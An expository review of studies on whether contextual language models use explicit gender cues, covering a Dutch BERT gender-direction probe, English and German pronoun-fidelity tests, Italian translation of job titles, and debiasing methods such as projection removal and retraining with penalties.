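In a static model, "plumber" has the same vector in every sentence, and so the same association with men. Given "The woman is a plumber", a contextual encoder could use "woman" to move the vector for "plumber" to the female side of its gender direction. This happens only if one nearby word can outweigh the associations learned from the whole training text.

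### A Dutch BERT and 5,148 short sentences

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a 12-layer BERT from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. To find a gender direction in its last layer, they collected nearly 10,000 uses of words such as "vader" (father), "moeder" (mother), "prins" (prince) and "prinses" (princess). They then trained a classifier to separate the male words from the female ones. It labels a vector **x** male if **g** · **x** + b is positive, where **g** is the gender direction and b is a constant. Its accuracy levelled off just above 92 per cent.

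The test sentences had the form "De vrouw is een directeur" (The woman is a director). Klein and colleagues calculated the product of the job title's vector and **g**, and counted the sentence as correct if the product's sign matched the subject's gender. A sentence was stereotypical if most Dutch workers in the job were of the subject's gender.

Many Dutch job titles have two forms. "Verpleger" (nurse) was once a male form but now often covers everyone, while "verpleegster" refers only to women.

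| Sentences | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.5% | 43.7% |
| Male subject, unmarked title | 93% | 40% |
| Female subject, unmarked title | 60% | 9% |
| Female subject, female title | 97% | 83% |

Unmarked titles of mostly male jobs fell on the male side 93 per cent of the time after a male subject and 91 per cent after a female one. Unmarked titles of mostly female jobs did so 40 per cent of the time after either subject. Changing the subject from "the man" to "the woman" therefore made almost no difference.

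Counting only the signs of the scores can hide a shift, because a score that drops from 3 to 1 still counts as male. But the scores for titles of mostly female jobs were split 40/60 between the two sides of zero, so a large shift would have changed the sign of some unless they all lay far from zero.

### Gender of the word or gender of the person

Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit cues often fail to override what the model has learned. That fairly describes this direction in this model, but it doesn't show that the model failed to encode that the director was a woman.

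The direction comes from nouns whose gender is part of their meaning. "Moeder" refers to a woman in any sentence, so a classifier can separate such words without using context. It may also pick up word endings, since "prinses", "koningin" (queen) and "hertogin" (duchess) have female suffixes like those on job titles. Klein and colleagues tested the classifier on words it hadn't seen, but "grootmoeder" (grandmother) and "stiefmoeder" (stepmother) both contain "moeder", so a classifier that relies on word form could still do well on that test. They acknowledge that their direction mixes grammatical marking with social associations.

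The choice of layer may add to the problem. BERT's last-layer vectors are used to predict the word at each position. For a visible job title, this requires the model to keep "directeur" distinct from "directrice", but not to record at that position that this director is a woman. The model could keep that information in an earlier layer, in another direction, or in the vector for "vrouw", where self-attention could use it when a later word depended on it.

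The results for female titles are also inconclusive. Klein and colleagues left out ungrammatical sentences such as "De man is een verpleegster", so it is unclear whether female titles would still have scored as female after a male subject. Their published formula for scoring job titles also omits the constant b. If b was far from zero, every score would be too male or too female, which could create or exaggerate a male default.

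The model is also small and learned from less than a hundredth as much text as Google's original BERT. A model trained on more text might make better use of the subject. The labels are rough too, since "artist" counts as stereotypically male although 41 per cent of Dutch artists are women.

German is a useful comparison because its nouns mark gender more consistently. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models, four of them encoders like BERT, on sentences such as "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (The vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends). "Tierärztin" means a female vet. Without any other cue, the models almost always preferred "sie" (she) after feminine nouns and "er" (he) after masculine ones.

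Relying on the noun's form is correct in German, so the strong effect of Dutch suffixes isn't necessarily a fault. An unmarked Dutch title applied to a woman is a harder case because its form gives little indication of gender. But Klein and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to interpret unmarked titles as male.

### When the text has already stated a pronoun

A more direct test of whether a model uses a cue is to give it one. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) first recorded which pronouns models preferred in sentences such as "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns." All the models preferred "his". They then added an introduction, "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full", which makes "her" the right answer.

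With the introduction, every model scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four pronouns. The best, an encoder called MosaicBERT, reached 95 per cent. Models did best with "he", worse with "she", and worse still with singular "they". An explicit cue can therefore often override the default of a model, including an encoder.

This is compatible with the Dutch result. To fill the blank, a model can copy "her" from the previous sentence without the vector for "accountant" becoming female. Copying is also easily disrupted. When Gautam and colleagues inserted one sentence about another person with a different pronoun, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 34 percentage points, while people made almost no mistakes. In German, where the noun provides a second cue, Mewes and colleagues also found large drops, and most errors repeated the other person's pronoun.

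### Three competing influences inside a model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how generative models arrive at these answers. One of its texts introduces a technician as "they" and then describes a customer as "she". The last sentence returns to the technician, with a blank for the pronoun. The correct answer is "they", but the most recent pronoun is "she" and the stereotype for a technician is "he", so each answer points to a different influence.

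The researchers ran six models on pairs of texts and copied part of a layer's vector from one run into the other. They searched for the part that would change the answer in the way each influence predicted. If copying a few directions from a text with a different stereotype changes "they" to "he", those directions carry the stereotype in a form that affects the output. The researchers found such directions for all three influences in every model, but the stereotype directions overlapped with those for the stated pronoun.

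They then tested how well the three influences together could reproduce the output of ten models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their formula gives each candidate pronoun a score:

score(pronoun) = w_G [it is the stated one] + w_R [it is the most recent one] + w_S [it is the stereotypical one]

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The formula's probabilities closely matched the models', with similarities of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Dropping the stated pronoun from the formula made little difference, and it improved one model's match from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotypes.

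That conclusion is less secure than the high similarities make it appear. The stereotype term alone scored between 0.870 and 0.991, so this measure barely distinguishes good explanations from incomplete ones. The formula also has a separate weight for each pronoun in the recency and stereotype terms but only one weight for the stated pronoun. The recency and stereotype terms can therefore capture a general preference for "he", which gives them an advantage over the stated pronoun term.

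Disabling parts of the model gives more persuasive evidence of competing influences. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, disabling a single attention head that seemed to copy recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46 to 90 per cent on 50 examples. The necessary information was evidently already in the model, but another influence had been outweighing it. A cue can therefore be present in the model even if it doesn't affect the output or show up along one direction.

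Training a model to reason step by step helps only a little. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions trained on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on six pronoun tests rose by 31 per cent in relative terms, but on the harder tests most models still did only slightly better than guessing. Part of the gain came from the models following instructions better, and some of their written reasoning relied on gender stereotypes.

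In *ProText* (2026), a benchmark of longer English texts, newer models misgendered the protagonist less than 5 per cent of the time when the text was about one person and used a gendered pronoun. They often assigned a gender when the text gave none, usually following stereotypes.

### Choosing a noun in translation

Translation into Italian resembles the Dutch test more closely, because the model has to choose a gendered job title. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books", "the librarian" should become "il bibliotecario", or "la bibliotecaria" if the pronoun is "she". A left-to-right model can't include the later pronoun in its vector for the English word "librarian", so it has to combine information from both words when it produces the Italian noun.

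*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions. The researchers also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to find each model's default.

| Model | Correct for women in stereotypically male jobs | Correct with both "he" and "she" | Masculine with "they" |
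|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 8.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 40.9% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Llama 2's 9.9 per cent is close to the Dutch BERT's 9 per cent, even though Llama 2 is far larger and the test measures its output rather than a direction in its vectors. The middle column is the best measure of whether a model uses the cue, because a model that always chose the stereotypical form would score zero on it. The scores are slightly too low because the automatic check found no gender in roughly a tenth of the translations and counted those as errors.

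Instruction training clearly helped, but it also lowered the model's accuracy for men in stereotypically female jobs, from 64.7 per cent in TowerBase to 58.4. Some of the improvement for women may therefore come from a weaker masculine default rather than better use of the pronoun, although the scores on matched pairs show that use of the pronoun improved too.

TowerBase also shows that giving a cue more attention isn't enough. When the models translated the job title, one attention head gave "she" an average weight of 0.11 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in TowerBase, yet TowerBase translated no better. TowerInstruct translated much better, though its average weight was only slightly higher, at 0.19.

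Llama 2 dates from 2023, and all the models in the table are small by current standards. The results show that size and contextual vectors don't guarantee that a model will use an explicit cue, but they are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 fail to use one.

### Removing gender from the input layer

If a stereotype is stored in the input vector for "plumber", correcting that vector should weaken the stereotype in every later layer. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tried this with ELMo and BERT in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. They measured bias through inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" neither implies nor contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet", but a program using GloVe vectors gave contradiction a probability of 0.65. When the second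 sentence was "The man owns a cabinet", the program's most likely answer was that it followed from the first.

The researchers generated over two million such pairs, for which the right answer is always "neither". To remove gender, they subtracted from each word's vector the part that lay along the direction from "he" to "she":

new **v** = **v** − (**v** · **g**) **g**

where **g** has length 1. As a control, they removed random directions instead. The table shows the share of pairs that each program correctly judged neutral.

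| Vectors corrected | Before | Gender removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| ELMo, all layers | 0.391 | 0.419 | 0.412 |
| ELMo, input layer only | 0.391 | 0.502 | 0.402 |
| BERT, input layer, after training on the task | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.388 |
| BERT, input layer, during and after that training | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.296 |

Correcting all of ELMo's layers did little better than removing a random direction, while correcting only the input layer worked about as well as correcting GloVe. The order of the steps probably explains this. When all layers were corrected, ELMo had already computed its upper layers from uncorrected input vectors, so gender information could have spread into other directions before the correction. When only the input layer was corrected, ELMo computed the upper layers from vectors that already lacked the gender direction.

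BERT improved only when the correction was applied during training on the inference task. Applying it later did not help, because BERT had already learned to depend on the information that the correction removed. Accuracy on ordinary inference questions hardly changed, at 90.22 per cent without the correction and 90.23 with it.

These results suggest that gender associations enter through the input layer, but they don't show that the associations belong to the job titles. Dev and colleagues corrected every word, including "man" and "woman". Making those two words more alike would also produce more neutral answers, even if "driver" kept its association with men. The correction could also make the model worse at using "she" as a cue, which the inference test doesn't measure.

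Nearly half the pairs were still wrong after the best correction. The remaining errors could come from other directions, from later layers or from stereotypes in the inference training data. For nationality, the method raised the neutral share from 0.760 to 0.887 in GloVe but lowered it from 0.776 to 0.745 when applied to ELMo's input layer. It also failed for religion in ELMo. Dev and colleagues suggest that ELMo's later layers may reintroduce these associations from context, or that the correction damaged other information.

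### Retraining the later layers

Other methods change the layers that mix in context. Klein and colleagues describe one by Masahiro Kaneko and Danushka Bollegala, who found a gender direction at each layer and retrained the model with a penalty for job words that lay along it. A second penalty discouraged changes to the rest of each word's meaning. Klein and colleagues also describe work by Sheng Liang and colleagues, in which correcting a single attention head of BERT had little effect and correcting layers 7 to 10 had the most effect.

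Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, changed BERT's fill-in-the-blank training instead. When the missing word was an ordinary noun, they prevented the model from using gendered words to predict it. When the missing word was gendered, they prevented it from using the nouns. One version added a penalty for unequal scores within pairs such as "he" and "she":

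penalty = Σ |f(male word) − f(female word)|

where f is the model's score for a word before it becomes a probability.

They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, counting how often the model preferred the stereotypical one. A score of 50 means no overall preference. On sentences where grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, the score fell from 60.6 to 52.3 without the penalty and to 54.0 with it. On sentences that require knowledge of the world, it fell from 53.5 to 50.8 without the penalty and to 51.5 with it. The version with the penalty did slightly better than BERT at judging film reviews, but its score for judging whether sentences were grammatical fell from 57.6 to 54.1.

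A model can score near 50 even if it has lost useful information. In another version, BERT was trained to predict swapped genders and gave both "he" and "she" very low probabilities in "___ is a doctor". The probabilities were about equal because the model had nearly stopped predicting either pronoun.

The studies also disagree about where in BERT the associations lie. Yarrabelly and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's pronoun vectors and suggest that bias enters at the fifth layer, whereas Liang and colleagues' corrections pointed to layers 7 to 10. The two results needn't agree, because a classifier shows where information is easy to read, while a correction shows where removing it changes the result. Yarrabelly and colleagues also suspect that their classifier reached high accuracy too easily because it had so many numbers to work with.

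Neither Dev and colleagues nor Yarrabelly and colleagues tested whether their corrected models used explicit cues better. A model that has learned to ignore "woman" when it predicts "plumber" may no longer associate the job with men, but it could be less able to use the information that a particular plumber is a woman. A fuller test would check whether the model gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "The plumber said that", and whether it gives "she" a much higher probability once the text has introduced the plumber as a woman.
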